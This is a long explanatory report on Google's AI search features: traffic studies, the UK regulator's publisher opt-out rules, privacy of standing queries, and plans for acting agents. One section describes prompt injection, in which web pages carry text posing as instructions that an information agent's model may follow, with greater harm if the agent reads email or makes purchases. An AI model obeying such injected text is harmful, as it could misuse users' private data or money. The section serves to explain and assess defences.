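Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches in the study, so they reduced clicks to websites by roughly 10 per 100 searches. The groups made about the same number of searches, which counts against the idea that Overviews make up for lost clicks by getting people to search more. But Reid's argument is mostly about habits, and the study's two weeks are a short time for those to change.

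A third group had all their searches redirected to AI Mode. This should be the most relevant group, since people create information agents in AI Mode, but its results are the least reliable. Many participants dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the redirection. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers much less than the control group, but they may have been people who didn't much want to visit websites anyway.

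*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), from the American polling and research organisation Pew Research Center, found a similar pattern a year earlier in browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an Overview, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits and ended their browsing session after 26%. When it didn't, the figures were 15% and 16%. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but without random assignment they couldn't show that Overviews were the cause.

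Only about 1% of visits to a page with an Overview led to a click on a source that the Overview cited. The study counted at most three sources per Overview, so the true figure may be a little higher. If alerts led to clicks at the same rate, the summer camp would get 10 visits instead of 300. The rate for alerts will probably be higher, because an Overview often answers a passing question, whereas somebody who has waited two months for registration to open is likely to act on the news.

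The losses vary by site. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) found that Overviews reduced search traffic to Wikipedia, but it also discusses a study in which engagement on Reddit went up.

### Where "27% to 11%" comes from

*AI Overviews in Germany*, an analysis of more than 100 million German keywords by SISTRIX, a company that sells search data, reports that Overviews cut the click-through rate of Google's first result from 27% to 11%. Click-through rate is the share of a link's views that lead to a click. These figures are widely repeated, and Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Cut Germany's Top Organic CTR By 59%* helped spread them.

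Some of the gap between the two percentages would probably exist without Overviews, because the figures cover different sets of searches rather than the same searches before and after Overviews arrived. The 27% is the average for results pages in general, and the 11% is for pages with an Overview. Google mostly shows Overviews for questions about facts, and a page that answers "how long do colds last" may always have had a lower click-through rate than the home page of a bank that people search for by name.

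The loss is also much smaller across all searches, because only about 20% of the keywords brought up an Overview. SISTRIX estimates the loss at 265 million clicks a month, or 6.6% of all clicks on ordinary results in Germany. Recipe sites lost just over 1%, parenting sites more than 24%, and a few specialist health sites about 30%. The weather site wetter.com lost 0.18%.

Shops and booking sites lost very little traffic, because Google rarely showed Overviews to people who wanted to buy something. Information agents may take more of their traffic, since Google recommends the agents for things like finding out when products come back into stock. But a shop that loses visits from people checking its stock still gets the sale if the buyer follows the agent's link.

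Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* makes a fairer comparison over time. Ahrefs, which also sells search data, looked at the click-through rate of the first result for keywords that had an Overview in December 2025. That rate had fallen from 7.3% in December 2023, before Overviews existed, to 1.6%. But the rate for informational keywords, which Ahrefs used as a baseline, had also fallen, from 7.6% to 3.9%. If the rate for the Overview keywords had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been 3.7%. The actual rate was 58% lower than that. By this method, about three fifths of the original drop had other causes.

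Click-through rates may have improved a little since then. According to the marketing agency Seer Interactive, the rate for searches with an Overview rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Seer's new chart gave 1.8% for July 2025, while an earlier one had apparently given 0.57%, so the trend may not be very reliable. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) also shows a rise for searches without an Overview, from 3.2% to 3.8%, which suggests that some of the recovery was unrelated to Overviews.

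Individual publishers' losses are harder to interpret. Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews launched two years into that period, so they can't explain all of the lost traffic.

### Google's replies on traffic

Google has disputed the outside studies. In an August 2025 post, it said that the number of clicks from Search was "relatively stable" and that reports of dramatic declines often used flawed methods. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* objected that the post included no figures, and pointed out that if people search more while total clicks stay the same, clicks per search must fall. Google and the studies could both be right, since Google was describing total clicks and most of the studies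 measure a click rate.

Google also argues that Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and quickly goes back. If so, searching without Overviews should be more annoying. But in Agarwal and Sen's study, participants who had gone two weeks without Overviews said they were just as satisfied and found information just as easily. This is some evidence against Google's argument, though a survey at the end of two weeks could miss a few seconds saved on each search.

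Google finally gave some numbers on 1 December 2026, when it said its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week" (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). Nobody can tell whether this is a gain or a loss unless they know how many clicks the same searches would have produced without these features.

Google added that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked a number of websites, mostly publishers', the same day and found that the click-through rate was usually lower in AI features. The sites appeared in these features more often than in an earlier period, but the click-through rate had fallen for most of them. Wilson-Beales, who writes about publishing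 strategy, warned that the sites weren't a fair sample of the web.

### Publishers' other objections

Publishers also object that they had no real choice about appearing in AI answers. Google uses the same crawler, the program that fetches pages, for ordinary results and AI answers. Until this year, a publisher that wanted to keep its site out of AI Overviews had to use a setting called "nosnippet", which also removed the text under the site's links in ordinary results, as Search Engine Journal explained.

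The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) consulted on this in January 2026 and gave its decision in June. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) records what each side argued. Parts of it discuss "grounding" (giving a model web pages to base its answer on) and "fine-tuning" (training a model further for a particular job).

| What publishers and others asked for | Google's reply | What the CMA decided |
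| --- | --- | --- |
| The right to withhold single pages | It would need constant recrawling and confuse users | Required, with three extra months to build it |
| Control over fine-tuning as well as grounding | It has nothing to do with lost traffic and could make ranking worse | Required, but Google needn't remove what its models have already learned |
| Separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Search is one integrated product | Not required, because it would add complexity |
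| Separate crawlers for Search and AI | High costs and no added benefit | Not required, because better controls are more proportionate |
| Figures on how accurate the AI answers are | Rivals would learn sensitive information | Not required, but Google must explain how it measures accuracy |

Several respondents wanted an opt-in, which would require Google to get permission first. Google argued that parts of the proposal could put it under heavier restrictions than its AI rivals. The CMA kept the opt-out.

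Some publishers said an opt-out would be of little use because Overviews are too prominent for any site to leave. They wanted the CMA to move faster on payment. The CMA thinks the right to withdraw will help publishers bargain. It has promised further work on "a fair exchange of value" if necessary, but for now Google doesn't have to pay any publisher.

The publishers have a point about bargaining. Withdrawal hurts Google only if many sites withdraw, or if one site has something that no other site has. A theatre is the best source for its own programme, but the local paper, a ticket seller and several listings sites will all have the same dates.

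### What a site can refuse, and what it costs

Google began testing an opt-out with some UK website owners on 3 June 2026, the day of the CMA's decision. The opt-out is a setting in Search Console, Google's free tool for people who run websites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that the setting was available to all websites worldwide as of 31 August.

Google includes a site in its AI search features unless the owner opts out. Google's help page for the opt-out setting, *Search generative AI control*, says that Google won't link to an excluded site in its AI features or use the site's pages as input for AI answers. Owners can already apply the setting to one section of a site, so a newspaper could exclude its reviews but keep its news in. A change to the setting usually takes a few days to take effect.

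In return, the site gets no traffic from those features. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. Wilson-Beales mentions a report, which Google hasn't confirmed, that sites might also lose their place in the Top Stories box when it appears inside an Overview.

Opting out also won't bring back the clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured. Their extension removed the whole Overview, but when one site opts out, Google still shows an Overview written from other sites' pages. Google warns on its help page that this material "may appear similar to yours". The site could easily lose its link in the Overview without getting its visitors back.

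The setting leaves several things alone:

- Ordinary results, which a site can leave only with a separate "noindex" tag.
- AI training, which a site owner limits with another control, called Google-Extended.
- The Gemini app, as 9to5Google noted.
- Information that a business gives Google through other services, such as Merchant Center, where shops upload their products and prices.

The last of these matters for information agents. If a shoe shop withholds its web pages but keeps its Merchant Center account, an agent could presumably still tell people when a pair of boots is back in stock.

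### Do the controls cover background monitoring?

Google hasn't said directly that the opt-out setting applies to information agents. According to PPC Land, the setting's documentation covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover, Google's news feed. Information agents aren't on that list, but people create them in AI Mode and a language model writes their updates, so an update probably can't quote or link to a site that has opted out.

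It is less clear whether an agent can still watch such a site. Suppose the theatre opts out and then adds a show to its website. Google's software detects the change, finds the same news in the local paper, and sends an alert that links to the paper. The theatre's page triggered the alert, but the alert contains none of the page's text. Google says it won't use excluded pages as input for an AI response, but also that they may still help to "power Google Search as a whole", and either statement could apply here.

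The British rules give a site owner a better argument. In its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects Google to extend the controls to new AI features as it releases them. The controls should cover any service that produces a substantial amount of AI-written output from web content "in response to user queries". An alert that arrives two months after a query is still a response to it. These notes are the CMA's interpretation, though, and Google may take another approach if it can show that it complies.

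The CMA knew about the agents when it made its decision. It mentioned Google's announcement of 19 May, including the AI agents, and promised to monitor how Google introduced the changes. It also said growth in agentic AI could affect how Google uses publishers' content, and so whether the requirement still works. It hasn't ruled on information agents specifically.

### What site owners can see

Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced the first reports, which launched on the same day as the opt-out. They showed how often a site's links appeared in AI features, for which pages and in which countries, but not whether anyone clicked. A publisher who wanted to opt out had to do so without knowing how many visits it could lose.

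Google started adding clicks and click-through rates on 1 December. It is also adding "query groups", which show the general topics people searched for, because it says showing individual queries would break its privacy rules. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reported that these groups and a figure for a site's share of AI impressions were still to come.

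None of this separates out information agents. The reports combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. Many publishers asked for separate figures, but Google told the CMA that people move between the two and that separate figures would be volatile, and the CMA didn't insist. Google must also label clicks from AI features so that publishers can study those visitors with their own tools. The theatre could then see that someone came from an AI feature and bought two tickets, but not whether an alert had sent them.

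A separate figure for alerts would be useful because somebody who opens an alert in March about a question they asked in January might never have come back without it, while somebody who clicks on an AI Overview might have scrolled down to the same site anyway. The theatre can get a rough idea of the agents' effect by comparing its visits in quiet weeks with those on the day of an announcement. If agents are replacing people's own checks, visits in quiet weeks should fall.

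### The law in December 2026

The UK has gone furthest. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA impose rules on how the company behaves. The publisher requirement was the first of these rules. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and Google added click data two days before the deadline. The control for single pages is due in March 2027.

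The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* also forbids Google from punishing sites that opt out, for example by ranking them lower. The requirement applies to AI output shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, and runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or withdraws it. In the first year, Google must report on its compliance every six months, including how many publishers use the controls. Those figures should show whether sites see the opt-out as a realistic choice.

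The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses online content for AI. It is looking at whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly, or without letting them refuse that use and still appear in Search. The CMA said in its decision of 3 June 2026 that it would take account of any developments in that investigation. It is unclear whether the Commission has reached a decision since.

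The United States has no equivalent of the British requirement. In its monopoly case over Google Search, the Justice Department asked for an opt-out for publishers, but Judge Amit Mehta declined to order one in September 2025. That month Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews. The education company Chegg had sued in February. Both argue that Google uses its power in search to make websites supply material for answers that compete with them. The status of both cases as of December 2026 is unclear.

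American publishers can still use the opt-out, because Google offers it worldwide. But outside the UK, Google could narrow or withdraw it without breaking the CMA's rules.

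## What must users reveal, and what control do they keep?

To use an information agent, users have to describe what they want in some detail and let Google keep the request for as long as the agent runs. Google doesn't seem to have published separate privacy rules for these requests, so its general rules for Search presumably apply. Users can delete their history, turn off personalised ads and decide whether Search may use their email. On 30 November 2026, Google announced a way to opt out of AI training without giving up search history, but the option will take months to reach everyone.

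### What a standing query gives away

A single search often leaves a user's plans unclear, but a request to keep watching for something can reveal them. Someone who looks up flats in Leeds may be about to move, or may just be curious about what a friend pays. If they ask Google to keep watching for a flat available by 1 February, they are almost certainly moving, and Google knows roughly when.

The conditions a user sets can reveal more. British letting agents often want tenants to earn 30 times the monthly rent, so a limit of £1,200 a month suggests a household income of at least £36,000. Asking for a lift could point to a wheelchair, a pram or a dislike of stairs. Other requests are more sensitive. Asking for news of trials of a Parkinson's treatment probably reveals that the user or a relative has the disease. If someone asks to be told when a share gets back to the £14 they paid, they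 reveal that their investment has lost money.

Google can also learn from what happens while the agent runs. If the flat hunter raises the limit to £1,250 in December and £1,300 in January, the search is probably going badly. If they turn the agent off a week later, they have probably signed a lease.

The table compares the data the Leeds request would create with the examples in Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, a help page on saved activity.

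| Data from the Leeds request | Does Google list it as saved history? |
| --- | --- |
| The request, with the rent, lift, cat and date | Yes, as a search query |
| AI Mode's first reply, with nine flats | Yes, as an AI response |
| The device, language and general location | Yes |
| The letting agents' pages the user opens | Yes, as information from sites visited through Search |
| Each alert | Not by name, but it is probably an AI response |
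| The agent's record of flats it has already found | No |
| The date the user turned the agent off | No |

A person who checks by hand reveals much of this too. A flat hunter who searched every evening for 90 days would leave at least 90 entries in their search history, and the property sites would learn about the search as well. The flat hunter probably gives an agent more detail than those searches would reveal, but other companies may receive less. The agent also spares the user 90 evenings of checking, which is the main reason to want one. The loss of privacy is greater for somebody who would otherwise have searched once and given up.

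Alerts also pose a smaller privacy risk. People choose when to search but not when an alert arrives, so one about a medical trial could appear on a phone at work where coworkers can see it.

### How Google stores a request, and how to delete it

Google stores what it collects from signed-in users with their account and treats it as personal information, according to its *Privacy Policy*. For signed-out users, it uses an identifier tied to the browser, app or device. In August, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Asking Searchers To Sign In* (2026) reported a test in which AI Mode invited people to sign in to save something, so signing in is apparently optional for ordinary questions. An information agent almost certainly needs an account, because Google has to know where to send an alert weeks later.

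A setting called Search Services History controls whether Google saves activity from Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. Google began introducing it in the summer to replace part of an older setting, Web & App Activity. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that the new setting carried over people's earlier choices, so it was on for anyone who had left the old one on.

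Google keeps this history until the automatic deletion date the user has chosen, or indefinitely if they prefer. It gives no separate retention period for standing queries or alerts. *How to use Google's new information agents* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch guide from May, says active requests appear in the user's AI Mode history, where the user can refine them or turn them off. If that is still right, automatic deletion could remove a conversation while its agent is running. Google doesn't explain whether deleting the conversation, automatically or by hand, would stop the agent. It is safest to turn off the agent before deleting the conversation.

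After a user deletes a conversation from AI Mode, it can stay visible on the My Activity page for up to 24 hours. If the user began with an ordinary search and moved into AI Mode from an AI Overview, Google may keep two entries, and deleting the AI Mode entry leaves the original search in place. Turning off history doesn't delete past activity unless the user also chooses to delete it.

Google's reasons for using saved history include meeting any "enforceable governmental request", so government officials, as well as Google's software, might read a user's stored request about an illness.

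### The training opt-out

Google told users by email over the summer that it would start training AI models on their history from the seven Search services. Smalley (2026) reports in *Google to stop blocking search history* that many people missed the message, whose subject line didn't mention AI. Anyone who objected had to turn off their history altogether. Users and advocates complained, and in August a class-action law firm said it was investigating whether Google had used people's searches without their active consent. That is a reasonable question because Google carried over users' earlier settings, and someone who agreed years ago to let Google remember their searches may never have thought about AI training.

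In *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026), Google promises that the new setting will let people opt out of training without losing their Search, Maps and Shopping history. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* that the opt-out covers only future activity. Google will release it worldwide over the coming months. Smalley noted that Google named only those three services, which leaves it unclear whether the setting covers Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. Google didn't explain why it had changed its mind.

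The old choice may have been worse for information agents than for ordinary searches. Without history, people can still use AI Mode but can't return to earlier conversations, and Google warns that some features may not work. If agents are among those features, anyone who wanted one has had to accept training as well, and people who don't have the new setting yet still have to.

Requests that last for months also complicate opting out. If the flat hunter wrote the request in October and opts out in January, alerts that arrive in February should count as future activity, but the wording of the request is already in the older history. Google disconnects training data from people's accounts, filters it for identifying details and keeps it for up to four years, so deleting the original request may not remove a copy that Google has already taken for training.

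Human reviewers, including some from outside companies, may also read searches and AI responses after Google has disconnected them from accounts. Removing the link to an account helps, but a detailed request can identify someone even without a name. A neighbour, for example, could work out who wrote "Tell me when the house opposite my mother's in Otley comes up for sale". Google's filters might catch this, but identifying details are harder to filter out of a full paragraph than out of three keywords.

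When history is off, Google won't train on new activity, except for feedback. In AI Mode, submitting feedback through the thumbs up or thumbs down button sends Google the latest query and its results. If alerts have the same buttons, a user who reports a false alert could give Google the request they were trying to keep out of training.

### Personal Intelligence

Personal Intelligence has two levels, both limited to people aged 18 or over. At the basic level, AI Mode draws on a user's past searches and Maps activity, which requires history and a second setting, Personalized Recommendations, to be on. The user can then choose to connect Gmail and Google Photos, which lets AI Mode use things like hotel bookings and receipts.

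Google opened Personal Intelligence in AI Mode to people across the United States on 17 March. It was limited to personal accounts, according to Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026). By 1 November the list of supported places included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, according to the anoni.net community's *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026). It isn't clear whether the flat hunter in Leeds could use it. Google has said it plans to add Calendar and Drive, but Drive wasn't available on 1 November.

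Connecting Gmail is optional, but people who connect it give access to all the Search services, including Maps and Shopping, not just AI Mode. In July, Google separately began letting Americans link AI Mode to Instacart, Canva and YouTube Music (MacRumors, *Google Search Now Connects to Instacart, Canva and YouTube Music*, 2026). Data from linked apps can become part of a person's search history.

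Google said in its March announcement that AI Mode doesn't train directly on people's inboxes, only on "limited info" such as prompts and responses. On its help page about connecting apps, Google says that it also trains on summaries, excerpts and inferences from the emails that Search uses to answer a question, and that for a short email the "summary" may be the email itself. It advises people not to connect apps that contain anything confidential they wouldn't want used for training. Most people who followed that advice wouldn't connect their email.

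Disconnecting Gmail stops further access, but neither that nor deleting the original email removes what Search has already saved from Gmail. To remove that data, the user also has to delete the search history.

Google hasn't said whether information agents draw on Personal Intelligence. The agents run in AI Mode, and Google's example of a request about "my favorite athletes" would make more sense if they did. An agent with access to the flat hunter's email could find out when their tenancy ends and how much rent they pay now. That would save some typing but make it harder to see why the agent chose or ignored a particular flat.

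Users can control a standing query they wrote themselves more easily than ordinary personalisation, which Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* describes as trying "to guess what you want to find". They know what they asked for, can find it in a list and can turn it off. They also have more control than they would under the version in Google's patent that saves unanswered questions without asking. This advantage would shrink if agents began adding conditions from people's email. The personal knowledge agent that Google plans depends on "knowing you extremely well", according to an internal document quoted in McNeal's *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive 'personal knowledge agent'* (2026).

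### Can a request affect the ads people see?

Google can probably use standing queries to personalise ads, whether or not someone has connected Gmail. It already uses saved search history this way unless the user has turned that off, and it hasn't announced an exception for standing queries. The Leeds request would be valuable to a removal firm, a broadband company or a furniture shop, and would remain so for months. With a single search, an advertiser can't tell whether the person is still interested a week later.

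Google says it doesn't personalise ads using sensitive categories such as health, religion, race or sexual orientation, so the Parkinson's request should not lead to personalised ads for treatments. Google's examples don't include a planned move or a stock market loss.

Until 16 October, Google's privacy policy said without exception that it didn't show personalised ads based on content from Gmail, Photos or Drive. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) quotes the new exception, which applies if users "choose to make data from these services available" to other Google services with personalised ads. Google gives Personal Intelligence as an example. Ghedin called the wording vague and thought people could easily share something without noticing, given how often Google urges them to try its AI features.

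In response to the criticism, Google said that connecting apps is entirely optional and that ads won't be based "directly" on anyone's inbox or photo library. But the anoni.net community found that, according to Google's help page, Search can also use summaries, excerpts and inferences from them, and that "same info may be used to show you ads." Suppose the flat hunter connects Gmail, and Search finds an email from their landlord and notes that they must leave by February. Google could then use that note to show them an ad for a removal firm. The ad wouldn't be based directly on the inbox, but the flat hunter probably wouldn't care about the difference.

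Sood (2026) argues in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that people may be happy for Google to use a hotel booking to suggest a restaurant, but not want the booking used to choose their ads. This is a fairer complaint than the claim that Google is scanning everyone's email for advertisers. People who object can turn off personalised ads or leave Gmail disconnected. Google says advertisers don't get access to people's inboxes or photos.

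As of 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no public response from data protection authorities or advocacy groups. Existing law in Taiwan requires a company that uses personal data for marketing to stop when the person objects. Mainland China requires automated marketing to include either an easy way to refuse or an option that isn't based on personal characteristics. Neither law was written for ads drawn from summaries of email, and the community didn't check how they would apply.

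### Children, schools and employers

The rules depend on who manages the account.

| Account | Who controls search history | Does Google train on it? | Can the user connect Gmail and Photos? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult's personal account | The user | Yes, if history is on and the user hasn't opted out | Yes, where available |
| Supervised child's account | A parent can manage it in Google's Family Link app | Google gives no separate rule | No |
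| School account | The user, unless an administrator turns off the service | No | No |
| Employer's account | The user, if an administrator allows it | The help page gives no separate rule | No |

Google makes its clearest promise to schools. *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* rules out training AI models on these users' search history, and says administrators can stop pupils under 18 from turning on personalised recommendations. Google began introducing these settings in November and expects to bring them to the UK, the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Nigeria in 2027.

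An employer's contract with Google may contain stronger terms than the public help page. Even so, someone who wants alerts about jobs at rival companies would be wise to set them up on a personal account. Google hasn't published a minimum age for information agents, so it isn't clear whether a 15-year-old could create one.

### Pages written to mislead an agent

An information agent reads pages written by strangers, some of whom will want to mislead it. A fraudster could simply advertise a flat that doesn't exist, and the agent could pass on the listing because it fits the user's request. A subtler problem is prompt injection, in which a page contains text written to look like an instruction. The agent's language model may follow that text instead of treating it as something to report, because it receives the user's request and the page's text in much the same form.

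Ordinary AI search has this problem too, but standing queries make it somewhat worse. An agent keeps reading new pages for weeks, usually when nobody is watching. The user may also trust a notification from the Google app more than a link they found themselves, especially if they have waited two months for it.

The harm an agent can do depends on what it is allowed to access and do. An agent that can only search the web and send links might send a bad one, but the user can still check it. If the agent can also read email, a misleading page might influence what it does with private information. If it can spend money, a mistake may be expensive before anyone notices.

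Google is giving AI Mode more of these abilities. By August, Google had published a help article about making purchases and managing orders directly from AI Mode. Google hasn't said whether information agents can use this feature.

Some features still require the user to complete the task. AI Mode can add ingredients to an Instacart cart, but in the example from Google's *Connect more of your apps to Search*, the user checks out on Instacart's app or website. This is a sensible safeguard because the user sees the order before paying, but it works less well if people get used to approving whatever the agent has prepared.

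Google's more general advice is to open the links and check important information in more than one place. In June, its AI Mode help page had no specific advice about pages written to mislead the system. Developers can train models to ignore suspicious instructions and add filters that look for them, but there seem to be no public tests of how well information agents resist such pages. The 2026 study of AI Overviews didn't test this.

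A powerful agent could still be unsafe even if its safeguards stopped most attacks. Suppose each of a million agents meets one malicious page in three months, and the safeguards stop 99% of them. About 10,000 agents would still be misled. That would mean 10,000 bad alerts, many of which people would ignore, if the agents can only send links, but it could mean thousands of thefts if they can also read email and make purchases.

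## Where does Google plan to take Search next?

Google wants Search to learn what its users care about, keep them up to date before they ask, and eventually run errands for them. Liz Reid set out this plan in an internal document in October 2026. Google hasn't confirmed the plan, and it has no launch date. Sundar Pichai has promised consumers a general-purpose agent by the end of 2026, but for the Gemini app, not Search. Information agents do about half of what the plan describes, because they watch and report but leave the user to do the rest.

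### The October document

Reid shared the document with some employees, and Business Insider saw it and described it on 30 November. It covers "2027 and beyond" and calls the future Search a "personal knowledge agent". Reid told staff in an email that the change moves Search "from primarily finding to also doing", Schwartz reported.

The plan depends on models that are better at reasoning and planning, according to TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026). It also depends on material that Google has found hard to get, such as textbooks and medical writing for experts. Google would presumably have to license much of this. An information agent can monitor only sources that Google can access, so a licence for medical journals could make an agent that tracks trials of a Parkinson's treatment far more useful.

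Most of all, the agent would need to know the user's favourite sources, subscriptions, interests, projects and other apps. The document's aim is to "keep you caught up without you having to do any work at all". The flat hunter in Leeds had to write a request for an information agent, whereas the planned agent might work out from searches and emails that they were moving and start watching for flats by itself. It might also mistakenly do this for somebody who had looked up flats once to help a sister.

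Google also plans to rebuild its Discover feed so that people can follow a subject "even if no one has written about the topic before". TechSpot takes this to mean that the feed could generate material on subjects that publishers haven't covered. That could be useful when the material is based on a reliable source. Newspapers might never cover a planning application for one house in Otley, for example, but Google could summarise the council's documents for the neighbours. Without a source like that, the model might make something up.

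This part of the plan doesn't fit easily with what Reid said in March. Search Engine Land quotes her saying that Search differs from Gemini because people looking for information often "want to connect and hear from other people". A feed on topics nobody has written about would give them less chance to do that.

The document calls Google's mobile apps the "flagship" products of the new era and expresses hope that the agent will appeal to "global youth". Phones are the obvious place for the agent, since information agents already send alerts through the Google app. But Personal Intelligence is currently for adults only, so minors couldn't use the full version.

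EconoTimes' *Internal Google Roadmap Envisions Search That Learns, Advises and Acts* (2026) adds that the agent would act only with the user's permission. In its example of a business trip to Japan, the agent would plan transport, hotels and meals around the traveller's diary, budget and diet, then make the reservations once the traveller approved. It isn't clear whether this example comes from the document.

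The Japan trip would be a hard test. If it needs 12 bookings and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it has about a 69% chance (0.97^12) of getting them all right. Nearly a third of travellers would have at least one mistake, and a hotel booked for the wrong night can disrupt the bookings before and after it.

### Which parts has Google confirmed?

Google declined to comment on the document. The leaked plan could change or be dropped, but it comes from the person who runs Search, so it is much better evidence of Google's intentions than the 2016 patent.

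Google has also said similar things in public. On 19 November it said people could connect Google Wallet and Drive to AI Mode, and that AI Mode and the Gemini app would soon share more information about users' searches. Schwartz thought the plan sounded a lot like Personal Intelligence, which is a fair description of the part about learning but not the part about acting.

Google launched Gemini Agent for businesses in October. It works like a colleague with its own email address, and people give it a result to achieve instead of step-by-step instructions. On 28 October, during the third-quarter results call of Google's parent company, Alphabet, Pichai promised consumers the same experience by the end of the year, starting in the Gemini app, according to Europa Press' *Google prepara una experiencia de agentes unificados para los consumidores* (2026).

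| Plan | Source | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search learns a user's interests and acts for them | Internal document | "2027 and beyond" |
| AI takes over Discover | Internal document | No separate date |
| AI Mode and the Gemini app share more about searches | Google's public announcement | Soon |
| Agents spread to Chrome, Android and Workspace (Google's office software) | Pichai, on the earnings call | No date |
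| Consumers get a version of Gemini Agent | Pichai, on the earnings call | By the end of 2026 |

### From answering to acting

Search already does a few errands, but in most of them the user takes the last step.

| Feature | What Google does | What the user still does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overview | Answers a question | Decides what to do about it |
| Information agent | Watches for news and sends an alert | Opens the link and acts on it |
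| Universal Cart | Tracks the prices of products in a shopping cart | Decides whether to buy |
| Calls to businesses | Rings to ask about prices and availability | Chooses a business |
| Booking | Looks for free tables, tickets or appointments | Completes the booking on a partner's site |

Universal Cart is close to an information agent, because tracking a price is a standing query about one product. The calls to shops go further, because Google acts in the outside world and a shop assistant has to stop work to answer the phone. But a call that only asks about a price doesn't commit the user to anything.

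In *The future of search AI*, Haynes expected the Search agent to find the ingredients, add them to a cart on Instacart, the grocery delivery service, and order them. In Google's own example, the agent stops at the cart, and the user checks out with Instacart.

Stopping there makes sense because a wrong action can do much more harm than a false alert. The flat hunter valued a correct alert nine times as much as they disliked a false one, so an alert was worth sending even at a 10% chance of being right. Suppose the agent could also pay a holding deposit without asking. If a wrong payment did 81 times as much harm as a false alert and the benefit of being right stayed the same, then by the same rule the agent would need to be 90% sure before paying (81/(9 + 81)).

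If the agent prepares the payment and asks for approval before making it, a mistake wastes only the time it takes to say no, and the threshold falls back to about 10%. Confirmation therefore lets Google offer actions long before its agents are reliable enough to take them alone, but only if people keep reading what they approve.

"Permission" could mean that the user approves each payment, or that the user tells the agent once that it can spend up to £50 on groceries every week. The second saves much more effort but gives the user fewer chances to catch a mistake.

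### How Gemini Spark differs from an agent in Search

Gemini Spark is Google's general personal agent. TechSpot reports that Google recently renamed it Tasks and that it can send emails, call businesses and make purchases. It also has topic monitors, which resemble information agents.

Information agents and Spark differ mainly in what they do after finding something. If a suitable flat appears, an information agent sends the flat hunter a message with a link. Spark could in principle email the letting agent to ask about the cat and arrange a viewing. It isn't clear how often Spark asks for approval during this kind of work.

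Spark therefore needs access to more of the user's data and accounts than an information agent, which could work with only the request and a place to send alerts. An agent can't send someone's email without access to their account, or buy anything without a way to pay. Giving AI Mode access to Gmail and Photos is "strictly opt-in", according to Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*.

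Information agents are now free, while Spark came with Google's paid plans, including AI Pro at $19.99 a month in the United States. If Pichai's consumer agent is for all of the Gemini app's users, at least some of these abilities will probably become free. Tasks may be that agent under another name, but Google doesn't seem to have said so.

Search and Gemini are becoming harder to tell apart. Reid's distinction in March between productivity and information fits less well now that Gemini has topic monitors and the plan for Search is all about "doing". Someone who wants to hear about new food pop-ups can already ask either product. Reid's guess that a third product might replace both now looks more likely than it did in the spring.

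### The third-quarter earnings call

On the October call, Pichai said agents would be "a unifying layer across our products". Haynes (2026) concluded in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search were becoming one product. This was already under way by 1 December 2025, when Google started testing a way to continue from an Overview into AI Mode, according to PPC Land's *Google's Liz Reid on why search won't die when AI answers everything*. In July, Pichai was already talking about "one seamless search experience".

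The headline of Montti (2026), published six days before the call, goes further: *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Views Search Absorbed Into Agentic Layer*. "Absorbed" suggests that Search would disappear into something else. A layer across several products could equally leave Search in place and let an agent use it, as a travel agent uses an airline's booking system.

Pichai also said that people in the Gemini app were moving beyond chat towards tasks and agents. The app has reached a billion users, but that number includes people who only chat, so it doesn't show how many want an agent. Pichai thought Google was in a good position because people trust its products and because "all the context" is already there, which presumably means their email, documents and calendars.

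Investors were more interested in advertising. Growth in Search revenue had slowed to 12%, bringing revenue to about $63.3 billion. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* that executives said AI Mode earns less than traditional search, and that Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6% the next day, erasing nearly $500 billion of market value.

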